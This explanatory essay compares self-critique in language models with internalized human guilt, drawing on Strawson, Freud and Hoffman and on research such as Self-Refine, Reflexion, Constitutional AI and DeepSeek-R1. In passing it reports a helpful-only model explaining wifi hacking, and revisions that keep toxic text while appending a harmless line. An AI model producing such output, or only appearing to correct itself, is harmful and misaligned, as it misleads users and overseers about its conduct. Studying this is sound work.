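# Self-critique in language models and the internalization of guilt

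## Guilt as criticism taken inward, and the question about language models

Self-critique, in a language model, is text in which the model assesses its own draft or action. Suppose an airline uses a model to answer its email, and a woman writes to cancel two seats because her husband, who was going to fly with her, has died. The model drafts a two-line reply that quotes the refund rule and asks for a booking reference. Before the reply goes out, the model comments that the draft is unkind because she has just lost her husband and it doesn't mention his death. It then writes a second version that opens with condolences, explains the refund in plain language and no longer asks for the booking reference, which was already in her email.

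A human clerk might do exactly the same, and would probably wince while doing it. The familiar explanation for the wince is that a parent or teacher once scolded her for that sort of coldness, or explained what it does to people, and she can now scold herself. Psychologists call this process internalization, in which a person comes to apply to herself a standard that other people first enforced. They often tie guilt to it. The model's comment and the clerk's thought could match word for word. Whether they are alike in any deeper way depends a good deal on what guilt is, and most of what philosophers and psychologists have written about guilt does not concern computers.

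### Strawson on the reactive attitudes

The philosopher P. F. Strawson supplied much of the vocabulary in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy. The lecture addressed an old dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that prior causes settle everything anyone does. Pessimists feared that if determinism is true, nobody really deserves blame. Optimists answered that blame and punishment would still serve a purpose because they help regulate behaviour. Strawson thought the optimists had left out something vital, because most people who blame each other are reacting to how someone has treated them rather than thinking about social policy.

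Strawson gives the example of someone treading on your hand. It may hurt just as much if he does it by accident while trying to help you as if he does it out of contempt, but contempt makes you resent him in a way that clumsiness does not. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. Behind these attitudes is a demand for a certain amount of regard from the people we deal with, and being prone to resentment is part of making that demand.

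The same demand produces different attitudes depending on a person's relation to the injury. The injured person feels resentment. A bystander, who makes the demand on someone else's behalf, feels indignation. The person who caused the injury may make the demand on himself, and then he feels guilt or remorse, or at least feels responsible. Strawson called this last group self-reactive attitudes, and included compunction, the sense of obligation and shame, though he warned that shame is more complicated. He thought that in human beings these three kinds of attitude occur together, and that someone with one kind fully developed and no trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint".

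Guilt gets only a few lines in the lecture. *One Reactive Attitude to Rule Them All*, a later paper on the self-reactive attitudes, calls this neglect curious, because these attitudes matter a great deal on Strawson's own view. He distinguished two ways resentment can lapse. Sometimes a person has an excuse, such as not knowing or being pushed. We still regard him as a responsible person and go on expecting things of him. At other times we stop expecting things of him, because he is a small child, or deranged, or impervious to guilt and remorse. Then we take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The capacity for guilt is therefore part of what it takes to belong to the moral community.

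"Trained" is also the ordinary word for what developers do to a language model. Strawson was writing about people, not software, but his scheme explains why it matters whether a model's self-critique resembles guilt. If it does, that is some reason to doubt that management is the only sensible stance towards the model. Otherwise, a user who gets a rude reply has a fault to fix but nobody to resent. Strawson also allowed for cases between the two stances. Parents treat a young child partly as a creature to train and partly as a person, and he thought the child's rehearsals of moral behaviour gradually become genuine moral behaviour.

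### Guilt and shame

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt from shame by what the bad feeling is about, although people often mix the two up in everyday speech. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which telling a lie brings guilt and being a liar brings shame. Guilt is about a deed and makes people want to put it right, while shame is about the whole self and makes them want to hide.

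Both patterns appear early in life. Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, review experiments in which a researcher hands a child a treasured teddy bear whose arm comes off as soon as the child plays with it. Some children confess and try to mend the bear. Others look away and keep their distance from the researcher. Toddlers who reacted in the first, guilt-like way later helped the researcher with something unrelated more often and more quickly than those who showed the avoidance typical of shame. These comparisons had no control group, as Nikolić and Hepach point out, so a child who helped less may just have been upset about the bear.

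Two experiments they describe are more telling. In the first, children aged two and three either believed they had accidentally knocked down somebody's block tower or watched an adult do it. The three-year-olds did more to repair the tower when they thought the damage was theirs. The two-year-olds did not, which suggests that sympathy for the victim was enough to explain their help. The second experiment measured emotional arousal by how much the children's pupils widened. After accidentally causing harm, three-year-olds calmed down once they had repaired it themselves, but stayed aroused if somebody else repaired it. A child who only wanted the damage undone would have no reason to care who undid it. This is a demanding standard for the airline's model, whose second draft shows only that the fault was fixed.

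Guilt and shame are less distinct than the textbook contrast suggests. *When style meets strategy*, a study of how people regulate such emotions, cites recent work according to which the two overlap and their effects depend partly on context. Still, the contrast is good enough to classify the email case. The model's comment is about a particular draft and a correction follows it, so it has the structure of guilt. If the model had written that it was a worthless assistant and then declined to answer, its response would have had the structure of shame.

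However, the curt reply was never sent and harmed nobody, so there was no guilt in the strict sense, which requires that the harm has already happened. Some psychologists use a broader definition. Eisenberg (2000) quotes one on which guilt can come from anticipating that one will cause something bad as well as from having caused it. Kochanska and Aksan, who study conscience in small children, also count guilt that a child only foresees. The closest human parallel to the model's comment is therefore anticipated guilt, the kind that stops a person from sending a message.

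### Freud and Hoffman on how criticism gets inside

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, gave one of the best-known accounts of internalization. A small child depends on its parents and dreads losing their love. At this stage, "bad" means whatever would bring on that loss, and the danger starts only when a parent finds out. Freud considered this fear of detection rather than guilt, and he thought many adults never get much beyond it and behave well only as long as someone might catch them. Guilt proper begins when the child takes the parents' authority into its own mind as what Freud called the superego. Because nothing can be hidden from the superego, including wishes, a person can then feel guilty about something he only wanted to do.

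Aggression drives the process in Freud's theory. The child is angry with the parents for forbidding things, cannot act on the anger, and turns it on itself. This explains Freud's observation that a child of very lenient parents can develop a ferocious conscience, which would not happen if conscience simply copied the parents' severity. The prohibitions come from outside, but much of the force behind them is the child's own anger. Language models have taken in a huge quantity of human criticism, but it is much less clear what, if anything, would correspond to that anger.

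*A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* credits Freud with recognizing how much parents matter to a child's moral development, but criticizes his theory for offering little on how parents discipline their children. The psychologist Martin Hoffman studied that discipline. In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) traces guilt to "discipline encounters", in which a parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will. These encounters are very common. In his study of preschoolers, an average encounter took two or three attempts (one took seventeen), and the children gave in more than 80 percent of the time.

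A parent can win such an encounter through force, threats, or withdrawing affection. Hoffman was interested in induction, explaining to the child how its action affected someone else, such as "you pushed him, and now he's crying." Children already feel some distress at another's distress. Through induction, they learn that they caused it, and Hoffman thinks guilt develops from this knowledge combined with their distress. After enough encounters, the child links doing harm with feeling bad. Hoffman (2000), in *Implications for Socialization and Moral Education*, describes emotionally charged "scripts" that come to work independently of the explanations that created them. He considers the process successful if a person avoids harmful acts when there are no witnesses, or at least feels guilty and tries to make up for them.

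Freud and Hoffman disagree about most of how guilt develops, including whether it comes from anger or sympathy. For Freud, guilt shows itself as a need for punishment, while Hoffman looks for some effort on behalf of the person harmed. Yet both think a person has internalized a standard when no one else has to enforce it.

Guilt that doesn't depend on criticism from others can also arise when a person has done nothing wrong. Hoffman (2000), in *Relationship Guilt and Other Virtual Guilts*, describes people who blame themselves for harm they did not cause. The earliest cases come from a study of children aged 15 to 20 months who found their mothers looking sad for no apparent reason. About a third of the children seemed to think they had caused the sadness. They apologised and asked whether they had done something wrong, or spanked themselves.

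Hoffman concedes that these toddlers' behaviour doesn't prove they felt guilty, since they could have been copying others. He is inclined to see at least a rudimentary self-blame because of separate evidence from a follow-up five years later, in which the same children produced more themes of guilt in laboratory assessments than children who had shown no such behaviour. The same doubt is much stronger for a language model, because its training text contains an enormous number of apologies. A model that writes "this is unkind" has given very weak evidence of anything beyond an ability to write such sentences.

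### Marks of internalized guilt

These accounts yield a list of marks by which one might recognise internalized guilt. No single author gives it in this form.

- It arises without a prompt. Hoffman's scripts go on working when the parent who started them has left the room.
- It applies a standard that the person accepts. Malti (2016), in *Clinical-developmental model of guilt*, ties guilt to accepting responsibility for violating norms one has made one's own. Knowing that other people disapprove is not enough.
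- It concerns oneself as the one who acted, like the three-year-old who works harder on a tower she believes she knocked down.
- It is unwelcome. Guilt hurts, and people would rather be rid of it.
- It leads to repair and to changed conduct. Strawson noticed that to ask for forgiveness is partly to disown, for the future, the attitude one showed.
- It survives the absence of an audience. Freud's adults who behave only while somebody might catch them fail here.

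The email clearly shows one of these marks, since the model repaired the draft. Most of the others are uncertain. The airline's instructions may have told the model to check every reply for tone, in which case its comment was prompted. We also can't tell from the email whether the fault was unwelcome to the model in any sense.

Theorists disagree about which of the marks of guilt are essential. Kochanska and Aksan treat the emotion as what drives conscience, since guilt makes misdeeds feel unpleasant and this feeling motivates the child. Strawson thought that an offender who accepts punishment as his due shows an attitude that belongs with guilt and remorse, but he denied that "remorseful pangs" always or even commonly come with it. Freud went further and allowed for guilt that the guilty person is unaware of and that shows only in a search for punishment.

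Cimpeanu and colleagues study the simplest version of the idea, using simple simulated agents and no language models. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating earns more in any single round even though both players would gain from cooperating. Each agent counts its own wrongs, and when the count reaches a threshold, it loses some of its winnings. This loss is all that represents the unpleasantness of guilt in the model. Some of the guilt-prone agents then switch to cooperation, while others accept the loss and keep cheating. The researchers call this guilt for modelling purposes, although the agents feel nothing and some don't change their behaviour. It is debatable whether the word means the same thing here as in the clerk's case, and people argue about the same sort of question when they discuss language models.

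Nikolić and Hepach report that theories also disagree about whether a child must acquire the concept of an emotion, often by learning the word, before having the emotion. Toddlers are a hard case for theories that require the concept, because they behave as if guilty before they can talk about guilt. Language models are the opposite case, since they can talk about guilt at length but it is doubtful whether they have any other part of it.

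### Inference time, and the question

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set during training. They adjust these numbers repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting text and then at producing the kind of answers they want. The weights do not change at inference time, when the trained model is producing an answer, and this bears on several of the marks. The model writes a small piece of text at a time, and what it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next piece. The comment "this is unkind" can influence the second draft because it is in the input when the model writes that draft.

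Once the exchange with the widow is over, the comment has no further effect unless another part of the system has kept it. If another bereaved customer writes the next morning, the same weights may well produce the same curt first draft. Some systems save notes and feed them into later conversations, and a developer can train a new version of the model on corrected emails. Both methods carry the criticism forward, but they require a step beyond the exchange. In Hoffman's discipline encounters, the encounter itself changes the child a little.

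It follows that if a model has internalized any standard in its weights, it did so in training, and its self-critique at inference time only draws on that standard. This alone does not count against the analogy with guilt. Freud observed that remorse over a particular act presupposes an existing conscience, and the clerk who winces at her draft isn't learning a new standard either. But the fixed weights do cast doubt on the mark of changed conduct. The model's conduct changes from one draft to the next, whereas a person's guilt is supposed to carry over to later customers.

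The question is whether such self-critique is an analogue of internalized guilt or only a procedure that produces better text. Those who consider it a procedure think that a comment on a draft improves the next draft for much the same reason that a better instruction would, and that talk of guilt adds nothing. Others look for a functional state, meaning a state identified by its causes and effects. On their view, if the model's own wrongdoing triggers an internal state that pushes it towards repair, that state functions as guilt whether or not the model feels anything. A third group holds that guilt requires feeling. A fourth view starts from how people acquire a conscience and treats self-criticism as other people's criticism taken inward. It draws on *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018), which argues that reactive attitudes help build and maintain the capacities that make someone a responsible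 agent.

Some of this dispute is about words, but researchers can test much of it. If a model's critique of its draft seldom changes the answer, even the modest claim that self-critique is a useful procedure is doubtful. Researchers may or may not find a state inside the model that behaves like guilt. And a model that criticises an unkind email may still act badly when it has a task to finish and no critic is present.

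## How a language model criticises and revises its own draft

Developers have set up self-critique in several ways, any of which could have produced the airline's email. In the early methods, from 2022 and 2023, a program prompts the model to criticise its draft at fixed points. Current reasoning models, which write out working text before they reply, often check that text without being prompted. These differences matter to the comparison with guilt because they determine what starts the critique, where its standard comes from, when it stops and what remains of it afterwards. For instance, the first mark of internalized guilt is that it arises without a prompt, and a critique that a program requests on schedule lacks this mark.

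### The prompted loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known version of the critique-and-revise loop. Its motivating example, much like the airline's, is a person who writes "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, sees how rude it might sound and rewrites it. The method uses a single model with three prompts, one each for writing, criticising and rewriting. In the pseudocode below, a plus sign joins pieces of text end to end.

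```
draft   = MODEL(write_prompt + email)
history = draft
repeat up to 4 times:
    critique = MODEL(critique_prompt + email + draft)
    if critique contains "nothing to fix": stop
    history = history + critique
    draft   = MODEL(rewrite_prompt + email + history)
    history = history + draft
send draft
```

The first call to the model returns the curt reply. The program then sends the widow's email and this draft back with the critique prompt, and the model returns a comment that the draft is unkind. In a third call, the program sends the email, draft and critique, and the model returns the version with condolences. The next critique contains "nothing to fix", so the program stops the loop and sends the reply.

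In this setup, the program starts every critique, and without the second call to the model, the curt draft would have gone to the customer. The critique prompt sets the standard for judging the draft. Madaan and colleagues filled theirs with worked examples of good feedback, which pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a concrete change. A developer who wanted brisk replies could describe condolences as padding in the prompt, and the same model would probably cut them.

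The critique affects the second draft only because the program includes it in the input to the next call. If the program left it out, the model would rewrite the draft as if the critique had never existed. Madaan and colleagues tested a version of this. On a task that required turning a positive review negative or the reverse, their method scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback and 0 with none. On a task that required making code run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the feedback mattered much less.

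The loop helped with tasks of taste, such as writing engaging replies in a conversation, but barely improved mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was that everything looked good. The models of 2023 were better at acting on criticism than at producing it. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in maths and code and found that the critique put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent and proposed a bad fix in 61 percent. In only 6 percent did the model fail to apply good feedback correctly.

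Nothing remains of the critique once the program ends, unless someone saves the text.

### Lessons for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described a system that saved its critiques for later attempts. An actor attempted a task and an evaluator scored the attempt. After a failure, a language model read the attempt and the score and wrote a short account of what went wrong, which the program added to the input for the next try. The program usually kept only the last one to three accounts, because models of the time could take in only a limited amount of text.

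One test was a text game set in a household, where the agent had tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. A common mistake was to act as though it were holding an object it had never picked up. The program had the agent write a reflection whenever it repeated the same action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With this crude rule and up to a dozen tries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. Written reflections also seem to help more than a record of the failure alone. On questions about Wikipedia articles, agents that wrote reflections gained eight percentage points over agents that only saw their previous attempt.

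In this arrangement, the agent critiques its work after a failing score and stops once it passes. The evaluator sets the standard, and might be a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model. For the Wikipedia questions, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one, so those runs were not intrinsic self-correction, because the signal that the agent had failed came from outside it.

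A language model's self-criticism can carry over to later tasks as a written note. Suppose a model drafts a curt reply to a bereaved airline customer, and a supervisor rejects it. The model then writes a note that it should look for any mention of a death before it quotes the rules. Shinn and colleagues used such notes for another attempt at the same task, but the airline could save this one and add it to the model's input the next morning. The next bereaved customer would then get a kinder first draft, which resembles the changed conduct that guilt is supposed to bring. The change would last only as long as the program kept supplying the note. Agents built on current models often keep files of notes in much this way.

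### Written principles, and training on the results

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used self-critique for a different purpose. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. They then prompted it to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking.

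The researchers had written 16 such pairs of requests, which they called principles, and the program picked one at random for each round. It ran four rounds on every prompt, with no signal to stop early when little was left to fix. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. So far this is another prompted loop, using a standard that the developers wrote in plain language.

The second step changes the weights. Bai and colleagues paired each original request with the revised answers and left out the critiques. They then trained a fresh model, which had not written the critiques, on these pairs. They used close to 183,000 requests and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The model learned to give something like the revised answer straight away, without first writing a bad draft and a critique. A further stage of training used a model's judgements of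 which of two answers was less harmful.

A critique in the context can influence only the text that follows it there, whereas training on the corrected answer affects every later conversation, even those without a critique. After training on thousands of corrected replies, the airline's model would offer condolences in its first draft. Some people see this kind of training as the closest a model comes to internalizing criticism, but if so, it is odd that Bai and colleagues discarded the critiques themselves.

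Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique step was necessary. When they skipped it and asked only for a less harmful answer, small models did worse, but large ones did almost as well. Their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally better than the originals. One likely reason is that the request for a rewrite already specified what to remove, so the critique had little to add. A critique may therefore not show that the model has recognised its fault, since the rewrite could remove the fault even when the critique had misdescribed it. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

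### Self-checking in reasoning traces

Current reasoning models can criticise and revise a draft in a single call, without anyone having to run a loop. The model writes a reasoning trace before it replies, and the trace can contain a draft, an objection and a correction. For the widow's email, it might contain the curt version, then "wait, she has just lost her husband", then a better version. The customer would see only the last version. The checking stops when the model ends its reasoning and begins the reply, or when it reaches a length limit. This process does not change the model's weights.

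Asking a model to revise its answer in a separate step still has some use. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that this generally raised scores across recent models, though Gemini Pro improved only modestly on two hard benchmarks. It suggests that a model that already corrects itself while reasoning has less left to correct in a second pass. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that even within reasoning traces, most checks confirm the answer the model has already reached.

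The best-documented account of how models came to criticise and revise their own drafts concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company started with a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The company then applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more likely. The model wrote 16 attempts at each maths, coding or logic question. One simple rule checked each final answer and another checked that the reasoning was between the right markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

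Training then made the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. If an attempt went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer, training reinforced the correction along with the rest of the text. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the responses grew much longer. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one response, it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's researchers presented this as reflection that the model had developed on its own, given only the right incentives.

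This training rewarded correct final answers, but no simple rule can check whether an email is kind. For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek further trained its finished model, R1, using reward models, which score answers. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and it scored only the final reply. The one for harmlessness also scored the reasoning. If the airline used a model like R1, its judgement that a widow should get condolences would come partly from training on these scores and partly from the human writing it had trained on.

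### Where the habit comes from

Later research has cast a lot of doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning created the habit of self-correction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model DeepSeek started from already wrote "aha" and "wait" in its answers to 500 maths questions. One answer includes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", which looks much more like an imitation of human writing than a discovery about mathematics.

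Liu and colleagues also found a bias in the training formula. It spread the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length, so longer wrong answers received a smaller penalty per word. The growth in response length is therefore weak evidence that the model was reflecting more. More self-reflection in R1-Zero's answers also did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

The ability to correct a mistake appears even earlier, during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested copies of models saved at different points in this phase. Each copy received reasoning that contained a mistake, followed by the word "Wait," and continued from there. Even partly trained copies could sometimes correct the mistake, and they did so more often as training went on. Models corrected at least one mistake in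 reasoning from elsewhere in 231 of 240 combinations of task and saved copy, and at least one of their own mistakes in 154.

The lower figure doesn't prove that models are worse at spotting their own mistakes, because that test had fewer questions and used only ones that all the copies of a given size had got wrong. Both kinds of mistake reached the model as text in its context, and the same one-word nudge could work on either. This matters for the comparison with guilt, because guilt is supposed to concern oneself as the one who acted, whereas a model can correct faulty reasoning whether or not it produced that reasoning itself.

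Base models seldom criticise and revise their own drafts on their own initiative. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6 percent of cases on a set of maths problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what it takes for models to do this regularly. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Both performed poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30 percent.

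Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failed approaches, while Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, it caught up with Qwen. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, but filler text of the same length didn't help. They attribute this to reinforcement learning amplifying only behaviours that already appear in successful attempts.

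Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo-3, whose developers released intermediate versions, the word was nearly absent after the main part of pre-training. After a later phase whose data included reasoning traces, it appeared about four times per thousand tokens, or word pieces. The finished base model used it about five times per thousand, and reinforcement learning raised that to about twelve. But in 18 runs that started from base models without the word, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. After training on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 models that had lacked the word used it. Newer base models, such as the Qwen3.5 family, already use it before any further training.

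In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" by training it on 512 solutions full of the word, and then applied their own reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent, while "Wait", the most visible sign of self-doubt, disappeared from its output.

The word "wait" is still informative where models use it. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in some passages and let OLMo-3 continue from them. After reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 74 percent of the passages with an error and 25 percent of those without, compared with 47 and 20 percent for the base model. The word had become more frequent and a better sign of an error. They concede that they counted a word, and that a model can check its work without writing it. Qwen did something like this late in the Countdown training, when it stopped commenting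 on its failed attempts and just tried the next combination.

Reasoning models check their own work in a trace without anyone in the conversation asking them to. This is the clearest advance over the older loops, and it gives these models some claim to showing the first mark of guilt. However, Hoffman could not rule out that the toddlers who apologised to their sad mothers were copying other people. When a model writes "wait", researchers can often identify the stage of training at which the copying began.

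### The arithmetic of revision

Whoever starts the critique, revision fixes some bad drafts and spoils some good ones. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right at the start, *t* the chance that revision spoils a right one, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The share that is right after revision is then:

*a*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

"Right" needs a definition when the drafts are emails. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that any yes-or-no rule will do, provided it is the same before and after. The airline might pass a reply to a bereaved customer if it acknowledges the death, explains the refund correctly and does not ask for information already in the email. Suppose 700 of 1,000 first drafts pass, so that *a* = 0.70, and let *t* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.10. Revision spoils 35 of the 700 good drafts and fixes 30 of the 300 bad ones, which leaves 695:

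0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.665 + 0.030 = 0.695

The model is twice as likely to fix a bad draft as to spoil a good one, but the airline still ends up with slightly fewer good drafts, because good drafts outnumbered bad ones by more than two to one before revision.

Revision pays only if it fixes more drafts than it spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *at*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*t* gives the break-even condition:

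*f* / *t* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

At *a* = 0.70 the right-hand side is about 2.33, so with *t* = 0.05 the model would have to fix more than 11.7 percent of its wrong drafts. The required ratio rises steeply as first drafts improve. Reitich calculates that it must exceed 3 when 75 percent of first drafts are right and 19 when 95 percent are. At 95 percent, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 will become less accurate even if it fixes every wrong one.

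This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of answers marked before and after revision. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already divided self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports that one large Llama model lost accuracy when it revised its answers on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. The model fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4 percent of its right ones, but about 89 percent of its answers had been right to begin with, so it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

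The formula also explains much of the value of an outside check. In the Wikipedia experiments with Reflexion, the agent retried only questions that the evaluator had marked wrong. It never revised a right answer, so *t* was zero and the score could not fall. Self-Refine's tiny gains in maths grew to more than five percentage points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

If *t* and *f* stay the same from one round to the next, more rounds will not fix a bad procedure. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to repeated revision and shows that the chance of a right answer approaches *f* / (*f* + *t*), where the fixes and the losses cancel out. For the airline this is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.667, so the share of good replies would fall from 0.700 to 0.695, then to 0.691, and continue towards that limit. If only half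 the drafts had been good at the start, the same procedure would have raised the share towards two thirds. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated their instruction every round and also saw performance level off.

*t* and *f* depend on the request as well as the model. Zhang kept the first answers fixed and gave 11 models five instructions for revising them. All five lowered average accuracy, and the ones that pushed hardest for a change caused more additional errors than additional corrections. The critique request in Constitutional AI has a similar slant, because an instruction to identify ways in which an answer is harmful implies that there are some. A model given this request about a harmless email has to invent a fault or ignore the instruction.

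## The view that self-critique is only a procedure

If the airline's developers pasted the curt reply to the widow into a new conversation, said a trainee had written it, and asked the model to find fault with it, the model would probably write much the same comment, that the draft is unkind and doesn't mention the death. A clerk who saw that a trainee's email was unkind might be annoyed with the trainee, but she would have nothing to feel guilty about. Strawson distinguished guilt from indignation by whose act it was, but a critique-and-revise loop runs the same way whoever wrote the draft.

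People who see self-critique as only a procedure can also point out that, in a prompted loop, something outside the model determines when it critiques its work, what standard it applies and when it stops. People acting on conscience have to decide all three themselves. Reasoning models are harder to fit into this view because they start and stop their own checks, although researchers have traced much of that behavior to training data.

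The view also offers a simple explanation for why the second draft is better. A language model continues text in ways that resemble its training data, and in human writing, the text after a request for a kinder version is usually kinder. The request therefore makes kind words more likely, even if the model has not recognised anything wrong with the first draft. This would explain why the large models that Bai and colleagues tested rewrote harmful answers almost as well without a critique. Most of the direct evidence comes from research on moral self-correction, in which a model tries to make its answers less biased or toxic without outside feedback.

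### Correction without a first draft

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. One test included questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the text gave no clue. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but the larger models often gave the stereotyped answer. For the largest model, adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer cut the bias score by about 43 percent. Having the model first write about how to avoid bias cut it by about 84 percent.

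The prompt in this experiment included both the question and the request for an unbiased answer, so the model had no first draft to criticise. The "correction" is just the difference between answers given with that request and answers given without it.

In another test, the model filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. When asked to avoid stereotypes, the largest model made choices that barely correlated with the share of women in each job. When it was asked to match the employment statistics, the correlation was almost perfect. The model followed either instruction, and Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which result was fairer.

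A third test asked whether a law professor should admit a student to a class. With otherwise identical records, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. After an instruction to ignore race and some reasoning about fairness, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. The instruction seems to have shifted the model's decisions in favor of Black students, past the point of equal treatment.

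Ganguli and colleagues found this ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold, and later experiments found similar effects in models with fewer than three billion.

### The superficial hypothesis

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, studied what happens inside a model when it receives such instructions. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, the stereotype questions, the pronoun task and a third task that involved continuing a passage without being toxic. Self-correction improved results on all three. On the multiple-choice tasks, all the improvement came from the first request, while toxicity kept falling over several rounds.

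Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that is associated with toxic or biased text and measure how closely a hidden state matches it. On Liu and colleagues' toxicity scale of 0 to 2, the later layers scored about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best, so correction had made little difference. They proposed what they call the superficial hypothesis, that the correction instructions give the model a shortcut to acceptable output and leave most of the "immorality" in its hidden states unchanged.

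Other measurements supported the same conclusion. Attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, became less biased over successive rounds. But feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the model's store of knowledge, became more biased than they were without correction, at least on the multiple-choice tasks.

Liu and colleagues took 300 prompts from the toxicity task and found that the model's revisions followed a similar pattern in 87 percent of cases. The model tended to keep its original text, including the toxic phrase, and add something harmless at the end. In the airline example, this would be a reply that still quotes the refund rule and demands a booking reference, but ends with a sentence of condolence. A writer who had recognised what was wrong with the email would have changed those lines.

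However, the example that Liu and colleagues print is less convincing. It is a news report about a footballer whom US Soccer suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards", so deleting the insult would remove the point of the story. In the second round, the model added that many people had considered the remark toxic and insensitive. Describing the model as unaware of a toxic phrase is odd when it has just called the phrase toxic, though it may have been echoing the request for non-toxic text.

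The hidden-state results are hard to interpret too. When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction, accuracy rose from about 64 to 100 percent, but the hidden states still resembled those for biased statements even though every answer was unbiased. The measure may therefore be responding largely to the subject matter, because the question still contains the stereotype. Yet small differences in the measure predicted, with 88 to 98 percent accuracy, whether one instruction would succeed where another had failed, so a small change in the hidden states can evidently matter a great deal to the answer.

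*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reached a similarly negative conclusion from behavioural tests and hidden states. It also found that models made poor use of outside feedback. Liu and colleagues concede that they studied only one small model and have not found the pattern's underlying cause.

### Why repeated rounds level off

In their 2025 study of convergence, Liu and colleagues asked why moral self-correction stops improving, on average within six rounds. Their explanation is that the instruction activates a moral "concept" in the model, which then makes its answers less varied. They treat the chance of a given answer as a sum over two concepts, moral and immoral:

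P(answer) = P(answer | moral) × P(moral) + P(answer | immoral) × P(immoral)

Every term also depends on the text so far. Suppose that, with only the widow's email to go on, there is a 30 percent chance that the considerate concept governs the reply. Suppose too that the model offers condolences 90 percent of the time under that concept and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The chance of condolences is then:

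0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If an instruction to be kind raises from 30 to 90 percent the chance that the considerate concept governs the reply, the chance of condolences rises to 82 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on any fault in the first draft. It also explains the levelling off, since repeating the instruction can do little once the considerate concept is almost certain to govern the reply.

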